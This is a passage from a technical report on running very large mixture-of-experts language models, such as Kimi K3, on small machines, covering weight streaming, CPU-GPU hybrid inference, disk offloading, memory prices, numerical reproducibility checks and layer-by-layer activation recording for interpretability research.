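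V3 stores its experts in about 44,500 separate tensors, and allocating new GPU memory for each one during streaming would have been slow. The system instead reuses one fixed region of GPU memory, which must hold a whole layer's experts (11 to 17 GB for these models) for transfers and computation to overlap well. Wang and colleagues expect medium-length prompts to take longer on GPUs with less memory.

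Hybrid inference gains little from generating several answers at once, because each answer uses different experts and the CPU has to read them all. On this machine, KTransformers generated 22.7 tokens per second for one answer but only 13.6 for each of two, so the total rose by just 20%. Wang and colleagues had the GPU work on one group of answers while the CPU worked on another, which raised the total by 56% with two answers but only 61% with six.

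Kimi K3 fits the hybrid design less well than DeepSeek's models do. Its weights outside the routed experts take up about 110 GB, more than the memory of any single card a small group is likely to own. Suppose a 96 GB card holds 80 GB of them. For each new token, the CPU then has to read the remaining 30 GB plus 26 GB of routed experts. Reading these 56 GB at 300 GB/s takes 0.19 seconds, which allows about five tokens per second at most. Sending them to the card over PCIe 5 would take 1.1 seconds.

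#### Schedulers that choose a processor for each piece

Several systems from 2026 decide more finely what runs where. The scheduler from Sugiura and colleagues can keep a layer on the GPU, run it on the CPU, or hold it in CPU memory until the GPU needs it. While the CPU computes its layers, the link between CPU memory and the GPU is free to load the layers the GPU needs next. When generating text with OPT-30B, this was 1.5 times faster than filling the GPU and running the remaining layers on the CPU. With Llama2-70B, which barely fitted in the desktop's memory, it was 22% slower on prompts of 256 tokens.

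*Efficient, VRAM-Constrained xLM Inference on Clients* (2026) introduced Pipelined Sharding, which measures the speed of the CPU and GPU when the user installs it. It then prepares separate plans for different numbers of new tokens, so that reading a prompt and writing an answer can use different processors. Norn also changes its plan as the text grows, because a longer KV cache leaves less room for weights. Norn took 4 to 35 minutes to prepare its plans for each combination of model and computer.

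In a mixture-of-experts model the choice can differ for each expert. Moving an expert to the GPU takes the same time whether one token needs it or twenty, but computing it on the CPU takes longer for twenty. Lv, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment*, built a system called Apex that sends the busiest experts to the GPU and leaves the rest on the CPU. They measured the two processors' times for one layer of Qwen3.5-35B, with the GPU's time including the transfers:

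| Experts sent to the GPU | CPU time | GPU time | Layer finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.28 ms | 0.46 ms | 3.28 ms |
| 2 | 2.87 ms | 1.89 ms | 2.87 ms |
| 4 | 2.52 ms | 2.66 ms | 2.66 ms |
| 8 | 2.31 ms | 3.56 ms | 3.56 ms |
| 12 | 2.21 ms | 4.22 ms | 4.22 ms |

The layer has to wait for the slower processor, so sending four experts was best. Across three models of 35 to 106 billion parameters, Apex both processed prompts and generated text 31% faster on average than the best alternative.

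Gains of this size are welcome in a chat program but rarely determine whether an experiment is feasible, and nobody in this group tested a model near a trillion parameters. Apex is also less suited to research because its runs are harder to reproduce than runs with a fixed placement. It chooses processors according to speeds it measures during the run, so the same text may be processed on the CPU in one run and the GPU in another, and tiny differences in their arithmetic could appear in the activations.

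### Reading experts from disk

When CPU memory is also too small, software can keep the always-used weights in memory and read only the selected experts from disk. It caches recently used experts in case the next token uses them again. But the router in each layer selects experts only after the previous layer has finished, so the disk sits idle until then, and the processor then waits for the reads.

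DeepInfer-Mac ran a model of about 750 billion parameters on a 24 GB MacBook Air. The model uses 240 of its 15,360 experts for each token. The program keeps 7.6 GiB of always-used weights and a 4.5 GiB cache of experts in memory, and its total memory use peaked at 16.7 GiB. To reduce the wait for other experts, it runs the next layer's router early, on the data available while the current layer is still running, and starts reading the experts the router picks. The router's normal run still determines which experts are used, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't change the answer.

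Li compared three schedules, each starting from the same text and the same cache contents:

| Schedule | Tokens written per second | Expert data read per token |
|---|---|---|
| Read, then compute | 0.77 | 2.02 GiB |
| Compute cached experts while the others load | 0.92 | 2.01 GiB |
| Also guess and read the next layer's experts | 1.11 | 2.12 GiB |

Guessing made the program 21% faster than overlap alone, but it read 5% more data. All three schedules produced identical tokens. These runs began with a warm cache. On complete requests, which started with an empty cache, the program generated only 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second. DeepInfer-Mac uses MLX, Apple's framework for numerical computing, so PyTorch hooks won't work, and a researcher would have to change the model's code to save activations.

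WASTE ran Kimi K3 on a 64 GB laptop at 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second. K3's always-used weights take up about 27 GB even after compression, and each token needs about 17 GB of experts, which leaves little room for a cache. On this laptop, the cache supplied only about 13% of the experts needed, and the rest had to be read from disk for each token. With the weights on an external USB drive, one token took thirteen seconds.

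WASTE's developers say on the discussion page for Moonshot AI's K3 that a GPU wouldn't help much yet. Their Apple GPU version was 22% slower than the CPU version because generating a token takes hundreds of small multiplications, each of which depends on the one before. WASTE is written in C, without any Python, and supports only two models, both from Moonshot. It also handles one text per session, so it can't load the experts once and use them for many prompts. It is therefore poorly suited to processing a large set of texts, but it shows that one laptop can hold and run the largest open model.

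Both programs compress the experts further than the models' developers did, to between 2 and 4 bits per weight in DeepInfer-Mac and 3 in WASTE, so neither runs exactly the published model. EDGEO, described in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changes the model more. It replaces the router's choice of experts with its own prediction, so that disk reads never have to wait for the router. With EDGEO, a 35-billion-parameter model generated about 20 tokens per second using 3 GiB of active memory, but it needed extra training to recover the lost quality. EDGEO may be a good way to run an assistant on a small computer, but it is unsuitable for research on the original model.

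Processing a large batch of fixed texts doesn't require caching experts or predicting which ones will be needed. Together the texts will use nearly every expert, so the software can read the layers from disk in order. Accelerate and ZeRO-Inference can both do this, and they keep the original weights.

### Machines with a fast link

On Nvidia's Grace Hopper module, the GH200, there is little reason to compute on the CPU. *The GPU Memory Wall in LLM Serving*, an article based on a Master's thesis at ETH Zurich, gives the CPU's bandwidth to its own memory as about 500 GB/s, barely more than the 450 GB/s of the link to the GPU, and the GPU computes much faster. In a PCIe 5 server, the CPU's bandwidth to its memory is about six times that of the link.

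Weight streaming is the natural choice here and works with ordinary PyTorch code, but memory capacity limits which models fit. One module has up to 480 GB of CPU memory and 96 GB of GPU memory, too little for any of the three trillion-parameter models in their published form. Three modules have 1.73 TB in total, enough for K3. If each GPU ran the layers stored in its own module, and the links delivered the 190 to 350 GB/s estimated for running models, a full weight read would take roughly 4 to 8 seconds instead of 31. Nobody appears to have published such a run.

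The fastest serving programs rely on CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with a single command. On the GH200, this cuts the time to generate a token by more than 40%, according to the same article. But Python hooks don't run during the replay, so a researcher who wants activations usually has to turn CUDA graphs off. This causes little slowdown when the model is processing long texts, because each operation takes much longer than the command that starts it.

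### What enough memory costs

Wang and colleagues justified their CPU-based design partly by price, putting server memory at about $3 per gigabyte and the memory in data-centre GPUs at about $30. Server memory has since become far more expensive. GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026), dated 12 February, lists a 64 GB module at $820 to $950 under contract and $2,200 to $2,500 on the spot market. Contract prices had risen by as much as 80 to 120% in one quarter. A small research group will probably pay closer to the spot price, which is $34 to $39 per gigabyte for these modules.

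At those prices, enough memory to hold each of the three models costs:

| Model | Modules | Contract price | Spot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24 × 64 GB | $19,700–22,800 | $52,800–60,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 12 × 96 GB | $15,700–19,200 | $45,600–48,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 × 64 GB | $13,100–15,200 | $35,200–40,000 |

The totals leave out the processors, the GPU and the rest of the server. They are probably too low for December, because in mid-2026 TrendForce, a market research firm, predicted that contract prices would keep rising every quarter from the second half of the year.

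For K3, a group would spend over $50,000 to shorten a full weight read from about two minutes on a fast disk to 31 seconds with memory. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the experiment. At the disk's break-even point of about 117,000 tokens per pass, disk and memory give the same throughput. With a few thousand tokens per pass, or with many passes that each depend on the last, memory is about four times faster.

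A group that wants activations from a fixed set of texts should therefore start with a fast internal disk and PyTorch, and run all the texts through one layer before loading the next. CPU memory is more worth buying when the study needs generated answers, and hybrid inference makes the best use of it in that case.

| Choice | Large batches of fixed text | Generating text | Access to activations |
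|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Good if many texts share each pass | Very slow | PyTorch hooks |
| ZeRO-Inference | Good with large batches | Only for large batches of short texts | PyTorch hooks |
| FlexGen's schedule in a hand-written PyTorch loop | Best | Many answers at once, after a long wait | Full |
| KTransformers | Adequate for short prompts | Good for one or a few answers | Probably hooks on whole layers; difficult inside experts |
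| llama.cpp | Slow for long texts | Fair for one or a few answers | Callback in C or C++ |
| DeepInfer-Mac | Slow | Under one token per second for complete requests | Changes to the MLX code |
| WASTE | Poor, one text per session | About a third of a token per second on K3 | Changes to the C code |
| Streaming on Grace Hopper | Very good if the model fits | Good with large batches | PyTorch hooks, with CUDA graphs off |

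## Checking that the offloaded model is still the same model

A model streamed to a GPU can produce exactly the same logits (its scores for every possible next token) as one held entirely on that GPU. But many setups introduce small rounding differences, and some programs change the model itself. Researchers need to know which of these applies before they attribute a result to the published model.

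### When the results are identical

Copying weights doesn't alter their bytes, so the results can differ only if the GPU does different arithmetic with them. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that GPU arithmetic is usually repeatable for language models, even though thousands of threads run at once and finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. Some GPU operations depend on which thread finishes first. An ordinary forward pass doesn't use them, but some versions of attention do when computing gradients, so gradients can vary between runs even if the logits don't.

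Weight streaming gives identical results if the GPU, software versions, number formats, kernels (the GPU programs that carry out each operation) and batch shape all stay the same. The batch shape is the number of texts and tokens the model processes together.

### Where rounding differences come from

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Language models usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Each matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and a kernel may group them differently for a small batch than for a large one.

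Offloading makes such changes likely, because it frees GPU memory for larger batches and often splits long texts into chunks. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often the complete logits stayed identical when only the execution changed. They used vLLM, a popular program for serving models, in its default mode and in a mode designed to make results independent of the batch:

| Model and vLLM mode | Different batches | Different prompt chunks | Prefill instead of decode |
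|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, default | 60% identical | 54% | 14% |
| Llama3.1-8B, batch-invariant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma3-4B, default | 24% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma3-4B, batch-invariant | 65% | 0% | 1% |

The last column matters to anyone who generates an answer with one setup and later feeds it back through the model to record activations. Even with the same weights and tokens, the recorded activations may not exactly match those that produced the answer.

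Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. DeepSeek also wrote batch-invariant kernels for V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, but they help only if the offloading program calls them. Padding every batch to the same shape is simpler. *CoRun* (2026) reports that this kept generated tokens the same on three large models without special kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shapes and reports identical outputs in every test on a single GPU. With ordinary padding on a model split across two GPUs, agreement between runs fell from 100% with one text at a time to 22% with eight at a time.

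Padding may not be enough for a mixture-of-experts model. The number of tokens that reach an expert depends on every text in the batch, so changing one text can change the shape of the expert's computation for the other texts. Rerunning exactly the same batch avoids this problem.

In hybrid CPU-GPU inference, the CPU's kernels group additions differently from the GPU's, so the results will rarely match bit for bit. With schedulers such as Apex, results can also differ from one run to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists GeulPU, an open-source engine designed to produce bit-identical logits for models in GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses.

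Mixing number formats can cause larger differences. According to the automated code review on the discussion page for Moonshot AI's K3, using 8-bit integer instructions in WASTE would speed up prompt processing by only about 1% and shift the logits by 0.068. A preview version of KTransformers converts BF16 weights to 8-bit integers for the CPU and 4-bit integers for the GPU as it loads them. Moving a layer between processors then changes its weights as well as the order in which numbers are added.

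Computing in FP32, a 32-bit format, makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller than in BF16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, even though the model always chose the most probable token. In FP32, its accuracy didn't vary. The paper's program, LayerCast, stores weights at 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before computing. This suits weight streaming, because the transfer stays the same size and the GPU is mostly idle below the break-even token count. But FP32 arithmetic is much slower, so the break-even count falls.

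### How small differences become large ones

Rounding usually leaves the most probable token unchanged, but near-ties are common. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one setup gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, reversing their order. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that BF16 rounding made the top two tokens tie exactly at a median of 1.2% of positions.

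Once one token changes, the rest of the answer can differ too. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Studies that run the model on fixed texts avoid this problem because every run receives the same tokens.

They don't avoid a similar problem inside mixture-of-experts models. If two experts have nearly equal scores for the last place in the router's selection, a rounding difference can decide which one runs. For a 1,000-token text, K3's routers make 92,000 selections of 16 experts. If only one selection in 10,000 were that close, rounding could still change about nine of them. The affected expert ranks last among the 16, so it will usually contribute little, but the change alters the inputs to every later layer.

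It is also hard to tell which changes in expert selection matter. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) reports small-scale tests in which compressing the KV cache to 4 bits changed which experts were selected. Signals available during the run were no better than chance at identifying the changes worth reversing. Researchers should therefore record the selected experts as well as the logits.

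### Software that changes the model

Unlike Accelerate and ZeRO-Inference, programs for smaller machines often compress the weights further or run fewer experts, and these changes can be far larger than rounding differences.

WASTE replaces each group of eight expert weights with three one-byte references to tables of typical values, which comes to 3 bits per weight. The developers measured an error of 19.4% in the expert weights. Most of the other weights go from 16 bits to 4, with an error of 11.8%. If the errors are random, they add up in a matrix multiplication the same way the correct values do, so each expert matrix's output will also be off by roughly 19%. These errors may partly cancel later, but researchers can't assume that the activations are unchanged. Bambini tried storing the always-used weights at 3 bits too, and the quality of the generated text collapsed.

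DeepInfer-Mac keeps most always-used weights at their exact values but stores the routed experts at 2 to 4 bits. Li says that passing the program's correctness tests doesn't make the compressed model equivalent to the original. In an older test, the compressed model's top token matched DeepSeek's API at 123 of 141 positions (87%). The API was running a version from 10 September, while the local weights dated from 17 October, so the test can't separate the effects of compression from those of DeepSeek's own changes.

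The developers of KTransformers say that using slightly fewer experts, as in its six-expert mode, doesn't change output quality, but they give no measurements to support this. *WARP*, the page for WASTE's successor, does measure the effect on K3. It uses KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

| Experts per token in K3 | KL divergence from 16 experts | Top tokens changed (estimate) |
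|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.007 | 1–5% |
| 8 | 0.037 | 3–11% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 4–19% |

The last column applies a relation Felicio found in smaller models, where the share of changed top tokens was 0.13 to 0.57 times the square root of the KL divergence. This relation is only a rough guide for K3. With four experts, the model stopped following the prompt within a few tokens, although its next-token probabilities still looked close. A good average on fixed text is therefore weak evidence that generated text will be unaffected.

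WARP and DeepInfer-Mac predict the router's choices only to load experts early, so the routing doesn't change, but EDGEO overrides the router. The 35-billion-parameter version from Lin and colleagues does this in 32 of 40 layers when generating text and uses four experts instead of eight. Even after the extra training, it scores an average of 3.9 points lower than the original model on benchmarks.

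### What WASTE's logit check shows

WASTE's developers report that its logits match a PyTorch reference to within 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, but they don't say which weights the reference used. The automated review treats a similar figure as the effect of compression on the logits. If that were right, K3 with 3-bit experts would be almost indistinguishable from the published model.

It is almost certainly wrong. Using 8-bit instructions is a much milder change than re-encoding every expert at 3 bits, yet it shifted the logits about 19,000 times as much. The reference also can't have been K3 running entirely in BF16, because Felicio found that BF16 logits come in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. The developers must have compared WASTE with a more precise calculation, almost certainly one that used the same compressed weights.

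The close match with that reference is good evidence that WASTE's attention, routing and decompression code is correct. But WASTE and the reference contain the same compression error, so the match doesn't measure how much the 3-bit model differs from the published one. Lin and colleagues' element-by-element tests of EDGEO have the same limitation, because they compare it with weights that had already been compressed to 4 bits.

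### A test procedure

Researchers should set the pass criteria before running any tests, because they may be tempted to loosen them afterwards. In Project Navi's *Gate Discipline*, for example, attaching a tool for observing attention had to leave every token and logit bit-identical, and the attention values the tool recomputed had to stay within fixed error limits in 2,240 comparisons.

1. Compute a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each weight file and compare it with the publisher's. Felicio used this check on a copy of Llama-3-8B from an unofficial source. It proves that the files are right but not that the program loads them unchanged, so a few tensors should also be compared after loading. Expanding K3's 4-bit experts to BF16 is safe because BF16 can represent those values exactly. For a ready-made compressed file, a matching hash shows only that the download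 is intact.

2. Run a small mixture-of-experts model with and without offloading, using the same GPU, software and batch shape. The logits and activations should be bit-identical. A 96 GB card can also hold about five of K3's own layers, so the same comparison can test K3's code without a larger machine. A mismatch may reveal a changed number format or kernel. It may also reveal a timing error, in which the program overwrites a layer's weights before the GPU has finished with them. Li wrote tests that deliberately provoke this error.

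3. Run the same batch through the full model at least three times. With weight streaming, any difference needs an explanation. Then change the batch shape and measure how much the logits, activations and expert choices move. This gives the setup's normal rounding variation, against which to judge every later effect.

4. Save the inputs to a few early, middle and late layers and recompute those layers in FP32 with the published weights and the official code. One layer at a time needs little memory, so no machine has to hold the whole reference model. Lin and colleagues' tests found a relative error of 0.24% from BF16 rounding alone, so an error of several percent probably means that something else has changed. Li chose DeepInfer-Mac's bit widths in a similar way, by running real layers with the original and compressed experts and comparing the outputs.

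5. Compare the full model with a trusted copy on several thousand tokens of fixed text, recording the logits and the selected experts. Where the experts differ, check whether the scores were nearly tied. Forcing both copies to use the same experts then shows how much of the difference in logits comes from routing.

For the last test, total variation is more useful than KL divergence. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of next-token probabilities. In Felicio's 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means about 2% of top tokens changed.

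A trusted copy of K3 is hard to find, but a few hours on a rented server would provide one. *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) offers another, a 1,454 GiB version for llama.cpp that its makers call lossless. They compared smaller versions with it by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, using text from Wikipedia. The result of 1.345 ± 0.042 is too uncertain to reveal small changes. K3 has also probably memorised much of the text, since it gives the correct next token a typical probability of 74%. Newer text and token-by-token comparisons would make a better test.

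### How much agreement each claim needs

No standard tolerances exist. These are reasonable starting points:

| Research claim | Agreement to require |
|---|---|
| The offloading code leaves the computation unchanged | Bit-identical logits and activations with the same GPU, software and batch shape |
| Editing one activation changes the output | Bit-identical repeats of the unedited run, and an effect several times larger than the normal rounding variation |
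| The model uses certain experts for certain texts | Published weights and router, with different selections only at near-ties |
| A simple classifier can find a property in the activations | Layer errors close to normal rounding variation, and the same setup for training and testing the classifier |
| The model gives this exact answer | Bit-identical logits at every generated token |
| The model behaves a certain way in some share of its answers | Published weights, and a difference between setups much smaller than the reported effect |

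Comparisons between edited and unedited text need the most care, because people naturally run the original text alone and then run the edited copies in a large batch. The change in batch size could then look like an effect of the edits. Including an unedited copy in every batch makes the comparison fair and adds almost no time when each pass already has to read all the weights.

A study of compressed weights can still be useful if it names the compressed model it tested. To extend a finding to the published K3, a researcher can repeat the main measurement with the original weights on a sample of the texts. If the texts are fixed and total no more than about 100,000 tokens, this requires reading the full weights once, which takes about two minutes from a fast internal disk.

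## Recording and changing activations layer by layer

When software streams Kimi K3 from a fast disk, each layer takes about 1.3 seconds to load, and the software deletes the layer from memory after running it. A researcher who wants to record or change something in a layer has to do so for every prompt before the software deletes it.

### One load for all the prompts

The efficient procedure is FlexGen's layer-first order without the text generation:

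```
state = embed(all prompts)
for layer in layers:
    load(layer)
    for batch in state:
        run(layer, batch)
        save(what the study needs)
    add edited copies to state
    free(layer)
```

Most existing code runs each batch to the end before starting the next:

```
for batch in prompts:
    for layer in layers:
        load(layer)
        run(layer, batch)
        free(layer)
```

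With K3 and 100 batches of 1,000 tokens, reading from a fast disk, the first loop takes about two minutes and the second takes about 3.4 hours. A copy of a prompt whose activations are edited at one layer is identical to the original until that layer, so it can join the batch there.

*fpwap*, a Python library, uses the layer-first order for several model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen2. Its developers ran Llama-3.1-405B, a conventional model with 405 billion parameters, on a desktop with a 32 GB RTX 5090 and 128 GB of CPU memory. The run processed 256 prompts of 128 tokens each in just under 12 minutes and read 803 GB of weights from disk. On an 8-billion-parameter model, fpwap was 7.25 times as fast as Accelerate's CPU offloading.

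The 405B run could probably have included several times as many prompts in the same time. It averaged an estimated 37 trillion operations per second, while the same GPU reached about 170 trillion when it processed 10,000 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model. At the higher speed, the computation would have taken less than three minutes, so the GPU probably spent most of the run waiting for weights, although the developers say that the disk reads overlapped entirely with computation.

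lmprobe's *Large Model Inference*, a guide to another library, describes the same order for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Loading one mixture-of-experts layer takes about 18 seconds, so all 61 layers take roughly 18 minutes. The guide says that 20,000 prompts take about as long as 100. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so on a GPU that performs 200 trillion operations per second this should hold for prompts of up to about 140 tokens. With longer prompts, computation takes over.

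Neither library lists K3 as supported, so a K3 study needs its own loop. That loop should keep the experts in their packed 4-bit form until they are on the GPU and expand only a few at a time, because a whole layer of experts takes about 59 GB at 16 bits. It should also write the waiting activations to disk about every ten layers so that it can resume after an interruption, which fpwap can't do. Without those saves, a crash at layer 90 would lose everything.

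The layer-first order also affects which edits are possible in one read of the weights. Every prompt finishes layer 40 before layer 41 loads, so a researcher can average the layer-40 activations over a whole dataset and immediately add the average to edited copies. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another run, also works in a single read if the replacement comes from the same layer or an earlier one. Copying from a later layer to an earlier one requires a second read, because the earlier layer has already run when the replacement is computed.

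### Hooks under offloading

PyTorch has two main kinds of hook for forward passes. A pre-hook runs before a module (a layer or part of one) and can change its input. A forward hook runs afterwards and can change its output. Hooks on the same module run in the order the researcher attached them, so a recording hook attached before an editing hook saves the unedited activation. Hooks run only if the code calls the module itself, as in `layer(x)`, and not if it calls `layer.forward(x)`.

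Accelerate replaces an offloaded module's forward function with one that loads the weights, runs the computation and removes the weights again. PyTorch's hooks run outside that function, so a pre-hook on the module runs before the weights are loaded, and a forward hook runs after they are removed.

Activations are available in both kinds of hook, but weights are not. Between loads, Accelerate replaces the weights with placeholders that have a shape but no values, stored on PyTorch's meta device. Code that multiplies an activation by `layer.weight` inside a hook usually stops with an error, although some operations on placeholders return another placeholder. A researcher who needs the values can read that one matrix from the weight file, or use Accelerate's `align_module_device`, which loads a module's weights for the length of a code block.

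Accelerate also loads a layer's weights every time the layer is called, so looping over batches inside a loop over layers still reloads the weights for each batch. To save time, the code has to load each layer explicitly and keep it on the GPU until the last batch has finished.

A hook should copy the activations it saves to CPU memory. If it keeps a reference to the GPU version, that GPU memory stays in use, and a later operation may overwrite the values. Patching code must move a stored activation to the layer's GPU before inserting it, because PyTorch can't combine tensors on different devices. The code for *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters, does this for each stored vector.

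nnsight is a library that lets researchers write edits as ordinary Python inside a `trace` block and carries them out during the forward pass. It uses Transformers models, so `device_map="auto"` works there too. Several prompts can go into one trace and share each load, whereas a separate trace for each prompt reads the whole model every time. Recent versions require the code to access layers in the order in which they run.

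TransformerLens, another widely used library, gives activations the same names in every model it supports. Its original class, HookedTransformer, converts the weights to its own format and by default merges some of them, so it is poorly suited to a model that doesn't fit in memory. The newer TransformerBridge wraps the Transformers model and is the better one to try first. With either class, `run_with_cache` keeps every activation unless the researcher passes a list of names.

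### Why K3 needs earlier outputs too

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the next layer receives only that total. K3 instead keeps a separate running total for each block of layers. *Kimi K3: Architecture and SGLang Day-0 Support*, from the developers of the open-source serving program SGLang, explains this design, which Moonshot calls attention residuals. K3's 93 layers form seven blocks of 12 and a last block of 9. The input to a layer is a weighted average of the token's embedding (its starting vector), the finished totals of earlier blocks, and the current block's total so far. K3 computes these averaging weights separately for each token.

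*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts 186 of these averages in K3. There is one before the attention part of each layer except the first, one before the second part of each layer (the experts, in all but one layer), and one before the output.

A layer in K3's last block uses nine vectors for each token: the embedding, the totals from the seven finished blocks, and its own block's total. The layer-first loop therefore has to keep up to nine vectors per token between layers, which takes 3.9 GB for 30,000 tokens, compared with 0.43 GB for one vector per token. A loop written for ordinary models passes on only one vector per token, so it would not run K3 correctly.

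Attention residuals also change how much a patch replaces. In an ordinary model, replacing the residual stream at every token after layer 66 replaces everything the later layers receive. In K3, replacing the current total at that point leaves the embedding and five finished totals unchanged, so later layers can still get the original information from them. If the patch has no effect, the information may have come from an earlier block. To transplant the whole state, a researcher has to replace all seven vectors.

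The averaging weights are also worth saving, since they take up at most 3.3 KB per token. A large weight on an early block doesn't prove that the block matters for the answer. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) describes how to test this directly in models of this kind, by removing a group of sources from the average, scaling up the remaining weights and measuring the effect. This is easy under offloading because all the sources are already in memory.

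### How much to store

One vector for each layer of K3 comes to 7,168 values × 2 bytes × 93 layers, or 1.33 MB per token. Other choices range from about 450 times less than this to 22 times more:

| What to save from K3, at 16 bits | Per token | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selected experts in every layer | 2.9 KB | 88 MB |
| One vector after one layer | 14 KB | 0.43 GB |
| State needed to restart at one layer | up to 129 KB | up to 3.9 GB |
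| One vector after every layer | 1.33 MB | 40 GB |
| The same, plus each layer's attention and expert outputs | 4.0 MB | 120 GB |
| Scores for all 160,000 vocabulary tokens at every layer | 30 MB | 890 GB |

Writing 40 GB takes little time compared with reading 1.56 TB of weights. At the disk's break-even point of 117,000 tokens, the activations total 156 GB, so it is better to write them to a different disk.

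Storage becomes a problem in larger projects. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), researchers saved activations while models generated text. These activations took up about 3 TB, and saving them slowed generation so much that the runs took several weeks to months.

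Many studies need only the activations at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer. For 10,000 prompts, the last-token vectors from all of K3's layers take up 13 GB. fpwap saves only the last token by default, and lmprobe can store an average over all the tokens. Neither saves enough to restart the model from the stored activations later or to look at a different token position.

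The current block's total is probably the most useful vector to save after each K3 layer. The last total saved in each block is that block's finished total, so the 93 saved vectors contain everything needed to restart at any layer except the embedding, which the software can look up again. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes saving the same vector while training a smaller model with block attention residuals. This took a third of the memory that a simple implementation of full attention residuals, which draw on every earlier output, would have needed.

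#### Restarting from a middle layer

A restart saves time when all the planned edits are in later layers. Restarting K3 at layer 61 requires six saved vectors per token (86 KB per token) and loads only the last 33 layers, which takes about 43 seconds from a fast disk instead of 122. The saved state has to include every token, because attention at layer 61 uses all the earlier tokens. HookedTransformer has a `start_at_layer` argument for ordinary models, but it takes a single residual stream. Before using any restart code, the researcher should restart without an edit and check that the logits match those of the uninterrupted run.

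In 69 of its layers, K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. These layers have no table of how strongly each token attends to each other token, so a researcher can record attention patterns only in the other 24. When many prompts share a long opening, the software can process the opening once per layer, but it then has to copy the compressed memory for each prompt, because every new token overwrites it. Each copy takes about 6 MB per layer, by SGLang's figures.

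### Methods that need the output matrix at every layer

The logit lens converts a middle layer's activation into next-token scores, as if the model had ended there. It uses the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which a streaming program normally loads last. K3's output matrix is about 2.3 GB at 16 bits. The researcher can keep it on the GPU throughout, or save the activations and apply the matrix once at the end.

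In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) took the second approach on four GPUs. They saved activations while the model generated text, then applied the output matrix to all of them together and kept only the top few tokens. For 500 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, this took 20 seconds, compared with 833 for an older method that ran the model again for each layer. Rerunning would be even slower with offloading, because every rerun would load the weights again.

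With K3, the researcher also has to decide how to form the final vector when stopping at a middle layer. The full model averages the embedding and the block totals, using a separate set of learned values for this last step. Applying the same step to the totals available at the middle layer seems closest to the usual logit lens. Using only the current block's total would leave out most of what the model has computed so far.

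### Gradients

Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the layers, from last to first. Each layer's weights must be on the GPU again, along with values the layer computed during the forward pass. PyTorch normally keeps both in GPU memory until the backward pass ends. Even when Accelerate offloads the weights, PyTorch keeps the GPU copies that the backward pass will need, so the memory fills up.

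Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, built a training system that avoids the problem by handling a few layers at a time:

1. Stream the layers forward, and save the activations after every few layers.
2. Go to the last group of layers, load the activations saved just before it, and stream the group's weights again to recompute what happened inside it.
3. Stream the same weights in reverse order to compute the gradients, then move to the group before.

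MegaTrain therefore loads most weights three times. Interpretability work can manage with two. If the forward pass saves the state before every layer, the backward pass can load one layer, rerun it and compute its gradients before freeing it:

```
g = gradient of the score at the model's output
for layer in reversed(layers):
    load(layer)
    rerun(layer, its saved input)
    g = gradient at that input, computed from g
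    save(g)
    free(layer)
```

For K3, the forward and backward passes together take about a minute when the weights are loaded from CPU memory, or four minutes from a fast disk. Rerunning a layer and computing its gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the break-even token count is about half as high for the backward pass.

MegaTrain keeps saved activations on the GPU, so saving the state before every layer reduced its largest possible batch from 96 texts to 64 according to the paper's results table, or to 32 according to its text. An offloaded K3 study can keep these states in CPU memory, where 15,000 tokens need about 20 GB.

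A program can also save more values inside each layer to reduce recomputation. PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes a method that saves the results of slow operations, such as matrix multiplications, and recomputes the results of fast ones. It can also move the saved results to CPU memory. This makes sense when the GPU is busy. Below the break-even count, the GPU is idle part of the time, and the saved values would have to come back over the same link as the weights, so recomputing is probably faster.

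#### What frozen weights save

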